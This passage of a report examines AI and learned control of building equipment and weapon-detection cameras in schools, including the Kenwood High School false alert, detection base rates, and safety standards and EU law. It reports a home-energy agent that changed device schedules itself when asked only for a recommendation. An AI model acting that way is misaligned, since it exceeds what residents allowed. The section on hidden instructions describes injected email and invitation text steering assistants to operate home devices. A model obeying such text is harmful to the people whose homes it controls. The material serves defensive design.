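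The half marks make these percentages hard to interpret as success rates. A score of 86% on 100 device requests could mean 86 correct and 14 wrong, or 72 correct and 28 partly correct. For costs, He and Jazizadeh report 21 correct answers, 37 partly correct and 22 wrong, so only about a quarter were fully correct. In one wrong answer, the agent counted the credit for solar power as an expense. In others, it looked up the cooling record for a January when the house was being heated. Neither mistake would stop the program or trigger an error message.

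He and Jazizadeh attribute the low score for scheduling requests to a defect in the simulated devices, not to the agent's reasoning. The devices sometimes returned incomplete information about existing schedules. Real houses have such defects too, as the interruptions in the Indiana trial showed.

The most worrying result for safety, which the accuracy scores do not single out, came when a resident asked the agent only to recommend an energy-saving schedule. The agent analysed the household's habits, proposed new times for the devices and then changed their schedules itself. A designer could prevent this by withholding the tools that change anything until the resident confirms.

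GPT-4o was an old model when the study appeared, and a newer one would probably make fewer calculation errors. The trial also ran each request only once in each house, so it cannot measure how often repeating a request in an identical house would produce a different command.

### A trial in a working office

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) let a language model choose temperatures for real air conditioning. The model received indoor and outdoor temperatures, light levels, the office layout, the occupants' positions, earlier records and the workers' reports of how warm or cold they felt. From these it predicted the best setpoints for different times of day. The team reports energy savings of up to 47.92% and comfort improvements of up to 26.36% compared with the office's baseline operation. Asking the model to justify its choices from the data made its predictions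 more stable.

The savings are far larger than those in Luo and colleagues' trials, but the "up to" figure is the best case, and the baseline may have been wasteful. Sawada and colleagues used regression to check that weather and occupancy did not explain the result. They also cite a two-month trial in another real office, where model predictive control without a language model cut heating and cooling energy by 40%. A large saving is therefore weak evidence that the language model contributed much.

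It is also unclear how much human supervision the trial had. Neubauer and colleagues class it as having a human in the loop, while Sawada and colleagues write that the model determined the settings autonomously. Both descriptions could be true if the humans in the loop were the workers reporting their comfort. Their reports would be a much weaker safeguard than an operator who approves each setpoint, since workers can only complain after the room has become uncomfortable.

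Almost all the evidence from real equipment comes from the office trial, which lasted about seven and a half weeks. Of the 15 control studies in the review by Neubauer and colleagues, 12 used only simulation, two describe this office, and one used past records from a commercial building. A study of a hospital's chillers is labelled a field study, but its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant. The reviewers judged none of the 66 studies ready for routine use. They add that journals lag behind practice, so companies may have tried newer designs that the review does not cover.

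### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

In prompt injection, text that an agent reads, such as an email, changes what the agent does. This can happen because language models take in their instructions and their data as one stream of text and do not reliably keep the two apart. A faulty thermometer, by contrast, gives a cooling controller a wrong number but not a new instruction.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi et al., 2025) showed that text in invitations, emails and shared documents could steer Google's Gemini assistants. The study covered the web, mobile and Google Assistant versions, all in public use. In some of the 14 demonstrations, the injected text led the assistant to operate physical devices in the user's home. The researchers rated 73% of the risks they analysed as high or critical, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. That rating is their own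 judgement, but the demonstrations don't depend on it.

Office buildings have similar vulnerabilities. An agent that helps a facility manager may read equipment manuals, work orders and tenants' complaints, so anyone who can send a complaint can give it text to read. Neubauer and colleagues found that few designs check where such text came from. They recommend checking where inputs come from and what the agent outputs, in addition to following the usual cybersecurity standards for control systems.

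Accuracy tests with ordinary requests reveal little about this hazard. An agent that handled 3,000 ordinary requests correctly could still fail on the first one written to mislead it, because an attacker looks for failures that random sampling misses.

### What the security agencies advise

The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems, fire control and door access. The guidance is voluntary and written for owners of critical infrastructure, so it applies more clearly to a hospital's cooling plant than to a flat's thermostat.

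The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because the models can fabricate plausible but false information. The agencies describe a hierarchy of control layers, from sensors and valves at the bottom to business networks at the top. Predictive models typically work in the lower layers and language models in the business layers, where they may use data copied out of the control system.

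CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to it. That suits an agent that writes maintenance reports, but an agent that sends setpoints needs a path back in. For AI that does take part in control, the agencies advise owners to:

- limit active control without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them;
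- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation;
- log the AI system's decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines;
- keep operators practised at running the plant without it.

Neubauer and colleagues do not say exactly where a safety decision begins. They class comfort setpoints as low-risk and emergency ventilation and boiler shutdown as high-risk, and none of the systems they reviewed performed high-risk functions. This division works for most offices but less well for a care home in winter, where a comfort setpoint that is too low can leave a resident dangerously cold.

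### When the agent proposes and a fixed controller disposes

Designers usually put the agent inside a safety envelope by letting it suggest commands that a conventional controller accepts or rejects. For example, the controller in a flat might accept setpoints from 17 to 25°C, limit changes to 2°C an hour, ignore devices that are not on its list, and return to an ordinary timetable if it receives nothing from the agent for ten minutes.

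A controller that checks the agent's commands against fixed rules removes several hazards completely, provided the controller works. If the agent sends a Fahrenheit temperature such as 70 where Celsius is expected, the controller rejects it. It also ignores commands to devices that don't exist and blocks rapid switching that could wear out the heat pump. If the model is slow or unavailable, the only harm is some wasted energy. Engineers can test all of this without understanding the language model, because the rules hold for any command, including one that an attacker has inserted.

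Suppose the resident is 84 and unwell, and asks the agent on a freezing evening to save some money. The agent sets the temperature to 17°C, and the controller accepts it. The same setpoint would be sensible for a flat that was empty for the weekend, so the controller cannot detect the mistake from the setpoint alone. Raising the minimum to 20°C would protect the resident but would also prevent the agent from saving money when nobody is home. A better rule would have to account for who is in the flat and their health, and the fixed controller would then depend on perception too.

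Switches are even harder, because they have no range to restrict. One of He and Jazizadeh's test requests is "Turn off all kitchen appliances," which in a real kitchen could include the refrigerator. Both on and off are permitted states, but leaving the refrigerator off for a day is hazardous. The controller can prevent that only if someone has written a rule limiting how long it can stay off.

An attacker can also look for the most harmful command that the rules allow. For a thermostat, that command may leave the building cold overnight, but for a door lock it is "unlocked", which is a normal setting. It is safer to give the agent no tool for controlling locks, gas appliances or alarms.

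Human approval can catch some of what fixed rules miss if the approver has enough time and independent information. An agent that proposed a setpoint every five minutes would generate 288 requests a day, and few operators would check every one carefully. Operators who see only the agent's summary may also approve a command based on a false reading. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

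Constraint-enforcing layers, hard-coded fallbacks and independent sensor watchdogs are still mostly proposals for language models that operate building equipment. Neubauer and colleagues found none of them in current prototypes. They describe a study in which researchers instead used a language model to design a conventional feedback controller from a description of a building's equipment, then tested the controller in simulation. Such a controller can still contain a mistake, but it gives the same output for the same readings, and text such as an email cannot change it after testing.

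## Cameras that look for weapons: the Kenwood High School alert

Software that detects guns in camera images depends entirely on learned perception, unlike a heating controller, and a detection can bring armed police. A human usually reviews the detection before police respond. In October 2025, reviewers in Baltimore County, Maryland, correctly rejected a false detection, but police still held four teenagers at gunpoint.

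### How an image becomes an alert

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells Gun Detect, software that runs on a school's existing security cameras. In a press release about another Maryland district, Omnilert says the software checks for both a gun and physical behaviour consistent with gun violence. When the software finds a match, it alerts a person at Omnilert's or the customer's monitoring centre, who decides whether the threat is real. In a later release, Omnilert claims that its monitors can verify an alert in as little as three seconds. The system can then start a response within two more seconds, which may include calling the police, locking doors and sounding alarms.

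Baltimore County's school district introduced the system in 2023 and had it in every school by the spring of 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports the results of the county's review of the incident and describes the district's own human check. Staff in the Department of School Safety look at each alert. If they validate it, they notify the county police, and if they cancel it, nobody should take further action. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, for awareness only.

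### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The times below come from the county's review, except for the dispatch time. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* takes that time from the students' legal complaint.

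| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police officer who works with them review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:21 p.m. | The police dispatch officers |
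| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The image had already passed one human check before 7:04. An Omnilert spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, said the image closely resembled a gun and that the company verified and forwarded it within seconds. The district's reviewers took longer and recognised the object as a bag of crisps.

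The physical response to the false detection began at 7:17, when the principal contacted the resource officer about an alert that her colleagues had cancelled eleven minutes earlier. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why, and The Baltimore Banner gives the findings in detail. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators thought zooming in on a phone screen could make a user overlook the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

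In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, describes the same act as overriding the cancellation. The remedy depends on which account is correct. The district needs a clearer display if the principal didn't see the message, or a rule about who may call the police if she saw it and disagreed.

On either account, the cancellation was only a message, and people could still open the original image. A screenshot of that image went from the principal to the resource officer and on to the police, outside the system that recorded the cancellation. Ten of the alert's 15 recipients worked for the police department, and Omnilert says everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation, but officers were still dispatched. A dispatcher who had to check an alert's current status before sending officers would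 have caught the error.

IBTimes UK reports that at least six police cars arrived and that many of the officers had drawn their guns. They made all four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. According to the lawsuit, the officers had the picture of Allen but did not examine it before drawing their guns, so they also missed the last chance to catch the mistake.

The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police together. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It had told investigators that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to confirm this. If fewer people received alerts, fewer would learn quickly of a real gun.

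Omnilert first said publicly that the system had "operated as designed", and the superintendent agreed. That claim is about verification, since the software flagged a possible gun and people reviewed it, as the specification required. Validation also has to cover the text messages, the phones and the people holding them, and the whole arrangement was not right for a school that evening. In its statement on the lawsuit a year later, the company apologised to the students and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled, a requirement that nothing in the arrangement had enforced.

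Accounts still differ on what the software reacted to. A company spokesperson attributed the alert to how the bag was lit and other features of the image. The Inspector General concluded that the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an unidentified item extending slightly beyond his fingers. This conclusion fits Omnilert's description of a system that looks at behaviour as well as objects, but it fits less well with the district's assurance that all alerts depend on objects, not individuals.

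Allen is Black, and his family suspects that race played a part. The Inspector General found no bias, reasoning that the software does not consider a person's race or gender. But a detector that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes with some groups, for instance if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin in poor light. Only a comparison of false-alert rates between groups would show whether this detector does. The family also asks whether the principal would have called the police about a white student, which that comparison would not settle.

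### The gun that the cameras missed

Nine months before the Kenwood alert, Omnilert's software made the opposite error. It was running at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, on 22 January 2025 but raised no alert about a 17-year-old student's pistol. The student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another, and then killed himself.

The explanations differ slightly. A school district spokesman said in Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) that the shooter was too far from the camera. Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun was not visible, according to ABC 17 News. In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), an Omnilert vice-president said that there were cameras at the location, but the student did not brandish the gun in view of any camera that was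 running the detection software.

These accounts describe separate limits. A camera cannot detect a gun behind a body or a pillar. A camera without the software records the gun but raises no alarm. Distance also reduces the detail in the image. Suppose a camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a 90-degree field of view. At 5 metres, the image covers a width of 10 metres, and a pistol 20 centimetres long, seen from the side, spans about 38 pixels. At 20 metres, the image covers 40 metres and the pistol spans about 10 pixels, which leaves little to distinguish it from a phone.

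A survivor has sued Omnilert. According to WPLN, the company says in its defence that the district decided which cameras would run the software, and that the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting. If so, the system worked but did not cover the place where the shooting happened, which is the kind of insufficiency that SOTIF addresses. A claimed detection rate therefore means little without a map of where it applies. A school could make this map by having someone carry a replica gun through each room after hours and recording where the system responds.

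The district has since added the software to more cameras, and Omnilert now recommends enabling it on every eligible one. This closes gaps in coverage, but each added camera is another source of false alerts.

### Why almost every alert is false

As an illustration, suppose a district has 7,000 cameras, each camera produces one false alert per 1,000 days, and the school year has 180 days. Suppose also that one gun a year comes into view of a camera and that the software detects 90% of visible guns.

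- False alerts: 7,000 × 180 ÷ 1,000 = 1,260 a year, or seven a day.
- True alerts: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a year.

The chance that any given alert shows a real gun is 0.9 ÷ 1,260.9, or about 0.07% (one in 1,400), even though each camera averages almost three years between false alerts if it runs every day. The low base rate explains this, because visible guns are so rare in schools that even a small error rate, applied to so many images, produces far more false alerts than true ones. Raising detection to 100% would barely change the ratio. Cutting false alerts to one per 100,000 camera-days would reduce them to about 13 a year, which is still 14 for each real gun detected.

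Baltimore County's actual figures are of a similar magnitude. The Inspector General counted 9,500 cameras and found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. Engel, a lawyer, claims that there are 12 false positives a day, but no court has tested this claim. Across 9,500 cameras, that would be about 1.3 false positives per 1,000 camera-days.

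The students' side restates the Inspector General's finding as a false-positive rate above 99%. That slightly overstates the finding, because an alert on a police officer's own gun would be a correct detection that required no call. Even so, the finding shows that a confidence score is a poor guide to whether a gun is present. The Kenwood alert was rated 90%, according to the complaint. If that meant a 90% chance of a gun, nine out of ten alerts with that rating would show one, which is hard to reconcile with so few alerts needing police. A detector computes its score from the image, and unless someone has calibrated it on data from working schools, the score does not reflect how rarely guns appear there.

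### What human review has to achieve

In the example, a reviewer who wrongly passes 1% of the false alerts sends the police to about 13 harmless scenes a year. To keep that down to one a year, the reviewer can pass no more than one false alert in 1,260, and must still recognise the real gun when it appears. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 99.93% of the time.

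Two reviewers in sequence help if their mistakes are independent. If each wrongly passes 1% of false alerts, both will pass one in 10,000, or about one every eight years at this rate. But both usually see the same blurred image, so an object that fools the first is more likely than average to fool the second. At Kenwood, the second check caught the false alert that the first had passed. At a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, human review failed altogether. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* describes how a system from ZeroEyes, a competitor, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. The company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before notifying anyone, yet the school went into lockdown and the police came.

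Careful review also takes time. Kenwood's reviewers needed up to two minutes to reach the right answer, whereas the Antioch shooting lasted 17 seconds. If a gun first comes into view when the shooting starts, a two-minute review would end too late to warn anybody in the room, though it could still help people elsewhere in the building. A three-second check is fast enough to help, but the image of Allen passed a check that lasted seconds.

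Repetition makes the task harder. In the example, reviewers would see about 1,400 false alerts for each real one. If ten people shared the work equally, each would handle a real gun about once in 11 years on average, and they would get used to cancelling alerts. If their chance of recognising a real gun fell from 99% to 80% as a result, the system as a whole would catch 72% of visible guns instead of 89%, and nobody would notice from the daily record. A district could measure the decline by mixing staged alerts with the ordinary ones.

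Baltimore County's police seem to have already lost some trust in the system. One officer told the students that "AI is not the best", and another swore about "Omnilerts", according to the lawsuit as quoted in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. They made these remarks after the search, and any doubts they had beforehand did not stop them from drawing their guns. An officer who thinks an alert is probably false still has to allow for the small chance that it is real. CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that in a later false alarm, at the county's Parkville High School, staff moved students while police searched the building.

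### Evolv and the evidence behind its claims

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells a walk-through scanner for building entrances. It is meant to detect weapons while ignoring laptops and keys, so that people do not have to empty their bags as they would for a metal detector. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners and later attacked a classmate with it.

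The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, sued Evolv on 26 November 2024. In its *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), the FTC asked a federal court to approve a settlement order that both sides had already signed.

Evolv had claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, work more accurately than metal detectors and cut staffing costs by 70%, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing, and had often flagged harmless items. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the claims about effectiveness as both false and unsubstantiated. Lack of substantiation is a separate charge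 because US advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim, even if later tests support it. For the claim that the scanners were more accurate than metal detectors, a reasonable basis might be a trial in which the same weapons and the same school bags went through both machines.

The order bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about weapon detection, false alarms, comparisons with metal detectors and its use of AI. The company must also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools that keep their scanners won't learn from these terms how often the scanners miss knives. Utica's high school replaced its scanners with metal detectors.

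Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, has Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that they process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% of these, or about 4,200 a day, trigger an alert, nearly always for something like a laptop or a drink can. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the part of the next year that officials had counted. The low count could mean that the scanners deter people from bringing weapons, as school officials believe, but it could also mean that the scanners miss them. Evolv's scanners have found real weapons elsewhere, including a loaded gun in a student's backpack in January 2025.

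The scanners raise false alerts far more often than Omnilert's cameras, but a scanner's false alert normally leads only to a bag search. The harm from a false alert depends mostly on the response, and a district can change the response without changing the detector.

### Independent tests, and what makers and schools reply

In 2025 and 2026, there was still little public evidence of how well these systems work in schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual weapon detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. According to the paper, there is little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented a school shooting. Jacobs found few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes and little public data from the company on accuracy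 or false alarms.

Maryland's school-safety agency, MCSS (2025), is conducting a two-year study of ways to detect deadly weapons in middle and high schools and report them quickly to the police. In the first year, it documented which systems schools already use but did not test their accuracy. The published reports will leave out details of individual schools, so parents will not be able to look up their own school's coverage.

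Part of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. If testers carried replica guns past the cameras 29 times, in independent and representative positions, and the system detected every one, they could claim with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 90%, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Districts already have the records needed to calculate the false-alert rate. They could publish the number of alerts per camera, the share that reviewers cancelled and how long the reviews took.

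Makers answer critics mainly by pointing to other layers of protection. Omnilert's chief executive concedes that no system is perfect and recommends combining his with guards, training and metal detectors. The company also says that missing a real gun is the worst outcome, so it designs the software to send anything that might be a gun to a trained person. That threshold is defensible if a false alert takes only a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but much less so if it can bring armed officers. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Without also knowing how many false alerts it sent and how many guns it missed, readers cannot tell how often its alerts are right or what share of guns it finds. The company adds that it does no facial recognition, which is relevant to how laws classify such systems.

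Schools make similar arguments. Seminole County, the district in the clarinet case, called its system an effective deterrent but gave no figures on confirmed threats. Baltimore County still uses Omnilert in all its schools and defended it in November 2026 as part of a multi-tiered approach to safety, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

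That defence followed the lawsuit that the four students filed on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. No court has yet ruled on their allegations, which include negligence by the company. They want damages and an order barring the county from using Gun Detect or anything comparable until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing them. The county could meet all of those conditions without making the detector more accurate.

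## Standards and laws for learned control in buildings

A school's fire alarm and boiler must meet detailed safety standards, which depend more on what a device does than on how its software works. A learned model is therefore subject to few rules when it lowers energy bills, but very strict ones when it can keep a boiler from shutting down.

### An optimiser that changes chilled-water setpoints

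A cooling controller like the one Luo and colleagues tested commands a chiller that has its own protective controls, such as a cut-out that stops the chiller before the water freezes. The safety standards apply to these protective controls.

IEC 60730, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for automatic electrical controls, sorts control software into three classes. Class A software, usually illustrated by a room thermostat, is not relied on for safety. Class B software prevents unsafe operation, for instance by stopping a motor that overheats. Class C software prevents special hazards such as explosion, for instance by closing a burner's gas valve after the flame goes out. Class B software has to check its own processor, memory and clock, and Class C software needs stronger protection, often two channels that compare their results. The optimiser's work is comparable to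 Class A, which requires none of these protections. Even if the checks were applied, they would find corrupted memory but not a bad prediction from a model that was running correctly.

A cloud optimiser opens a path into the building's control network. ISA/IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, covers how to secure such connections. An engineer divides the network into zones and controls the connections between them, called conduits. The engineer assigns each zone a target security level from 1, for protection against accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. Restricting the optimiser's conduit to setpoints would stop an intruder from reprogramming the chiller, but not from sending a bad setpoint.

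In the EU, the optimiser must also be checked against the AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on systems classed as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. A building system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a gas boiler, whose own safety laws require a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure and some biometric systems.

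A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added that software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience and similar purposes is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because that condition omits property, an optimiser that could ruin a room full of servers without hurting anyone seems not to count as one, although the general definition still mentions property.

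A plant that cools many buildings might also count as critical infrastructure, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include district cooling under the supply of heating. But the draft excludes software that only optimises cost or performance, and it covers only operators that a national government has designated as critical. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, an identical system run by an operator without that designation falls outside the category.

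For critical infrastructure, the Commission counts only software that performs a protective function as a safety component, whereas the Act's definition also includes software whose failure is dangerous. A court might disagree with the Commission on this point. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

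### A controller that could affect a boiler's cut-off

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electrical and electronic systems. It applies to safety functions, such as closing a gas valve when the water in a boiler gets too hot. Designers work out how reliable the function has to be and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL). The level limits the probability that the function fails when needed or, if it has to act more than once a year or continuously, the rate of dangerous failures.

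| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a boiler's ordinary controls would let it overheat dangerously once every ten years, and its owner can accept one accident in 5,000 years. The cut-off can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which is in the SIL 2 band.

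Engineers can estimate how often a valve or relay breaks, but software does not wear out, so IEC 61508 prescribes methods for developing it that become stricter at each higher safety integrity level (SIL). These methods start from a written specification that engineers can trace through the design to the tests, and learned perception lacks such a specification. The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence as a way of correcting faults and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards.

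Testing alone is a poor way to show that a learned controller meets a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that acts continuously, SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million hours, or 340 years, of testing without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 340 identical controllers could accumulate those hours in a year, but only if nobody retrained the model during that year.

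Designers therefore usually keep learned software outside the safety function. In a gas heating system, for example, the learned controller calls for heat, but a separate temperature switch wired directly to the gas valve can shut off the gas. Assessors can certify the switch without examining the model, so the owner can retrain the model without repeating the certification.

A weakness of this separation is that someone has to check how often the learned controller will trigger the switch, as well as certify the switch itself. Suppose the controller overheats the boiler once a year instead of once in ten years. The switch is as reliable as before, but the expected accident rate rises from one in 5,000 years to one in 500. Restoring the original risk would take a SIL 3 switch.

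### Guidance on AI in and around safety functions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers that indirect effect. Its scope also includes AI inside a safety function and AI as a tool for designing one. The report sorts uses of AI into levels, illustrated here with a boiler:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
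|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, able to decide automatically | A model closes the gas valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, unable to decide automatically | A model diagnoses a worn sensor for a technician |
| B1 and B2 | Used only in development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions | A model generates or reviews the cut-off's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser makes the cut-off act more often |
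| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model drafts the monthly energy report |

A separate scale sorts the technology itself into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology. They are not enough for Class II, but other known methods can fill the gap. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. A small decision tree that a program can check leaf by leaf might qualify as Class I, while a large language model that controls a gas valve would probably be Class III.

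TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot be certified against it. A successor, TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The project began in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry for the requirements, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance keeps TR 5469's three kinds of use, and ISO/IEC plans to add general advice on how security threats affect safety. The examples were still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are published, a company that wants to use AI in a safety function has to persuade its assessor case by case.

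### Smoke extraction

Smoke extraction often uses the same fans and dampers as ordinary ventilation. A learned controller may manage them all year to save energy, but in a fire it could, for example, respond to a hot room by blowing in cool outdoor air, which would feed the fire.

In the US, NFPA 72, the National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code, sets rules for installing, testing and maintaining fire alarm systems. States and cities make it legally binding by adopting it in their fire and building codes. UL 864 is the product standard for fire alarm control panels, including those that operate smoke-control equipment.

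These rules handle the conflict mainly by setting which controls take priority. During a fire, commands from the smoke-control system override the building management system, and the switches on the firefighters' panel override all other controls. A failure in equipment that shares wiring with the fire alarm must not stop the alarm from working. The learned controller can therefore run the fans on an ordinary day, provided it loses control of them as soon as the alarm sounds.

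Putting a learning model inside the alarm system would be much harder. After a change to a site's alarm software, NFPA 72 requires technicians to test every function the change is known to affect, plus 10% of the other detectors and similar devices, up to 50. Suppose a building has 800 detectors, and an update changes how 20 of them start the smoke fans. Technicians must test the functions of those 20 and then 50 of the others, because 10% of the remaining 780 is 78, which is over the limit. Luo and colleagues' controller retrained every day, and no building could repeat this test that often.

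### Boilers, fans and self-evolving machinery in EU law

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) compare two kinds of heating software. One adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel. It has no safety purpose, but it counts as a safety component if the appliance is designed in such a way that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The other adjusts heating schedules to a household's habits. It is not a safety component, because its failure leads only to discomfort or a higher bill.

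EU law requires an outside body to assess gas boilers, so the combustion program would meet both conditions for high-risk status. The appliance's design matters because, if an independent cut-off reliably prevented the danger, the manufacturer could argue that the program's failure endangers nobody. For critical infrastructure, the European Commission tells companies to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm.

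Under the EU AI Act, a hotel's smoke-extraction controller is likely to be high-risk only if it counts as a safety component of a machine such as the fan. Smoke ventilators come under EU rules for construction products, which are not among the product laws that the Act lists. The Commission gives an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud-computing centre as an example of high-risk AI, but only if the centre's operator is a designated critical entity, which a hotel would not normally be.

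The Machinery Regulation applies to machines from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside assessment of any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data on safety-related decisions, keep the data for a year and allow people to correct the machine at any time. A controller that retrains itself every night is clearly self-evolving, but a model that the manufacturer froze before sale is harder to classify because it learned its behaviour and no longer changes.

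The Digital Omnibus exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months before that deadline, assessors may have to judge self-evolving components without the AI Act's more detailed requirements, such as those on training data.

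### A camera that triggers a lockdown

A smoke detector in a US school corridor must meet a product standard, but no comparable standard in general use limits how often a weapon-detection camera may miss a gun or raise a false alarm. Building codes generally require that people be able to open the doors from inside without a key, even during a lockdown. This rule limits the harm a false alert can cause inside the building, but not the harm from the police response outside, which was the danger at Kenwood High School.

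A camera system that only detects guns would probably not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission does not treat weapon detection as biometric, because it identifies an object and not a person. Makers who stress that their systems do no facial recognition are relying on the same distinction.

The answer could change if the software also assesses behaviour. The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the way a person moves. The Commission's examples include police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" to assess whether someone is likely to fight. Omnilert says its software looks at behaviour. If that means only detecting a raised arm with a gun-shaped object, it may be what the Commission calls a readily apparent gesture, which is exempt. If the software infers from posture that a student intends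 to attack, it looks like emotion recognition. The Act bans emotion recognition in schools except for medical or safety reasons, and it classes the permitted uses as high-risk.

Human review of every alert would probably not change this classification. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, but the Commission considers a specific evaluation of the case to be more than preparation.

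Classification also depends on where a system is installed. The Commission's draft classes cameras that protect the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk if the operator is a designated critical entity, but the same object detector would not be high-risk in a school if it did not analyse behaviour. Another passage in the draft excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. This is difficult to reconcile with the perimeter example, since intruders are third parties.

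The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to start applying to Annex III uses in August 2026:

| Type of system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as emotion recognition and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products, such as gas boilers | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, at the latest |

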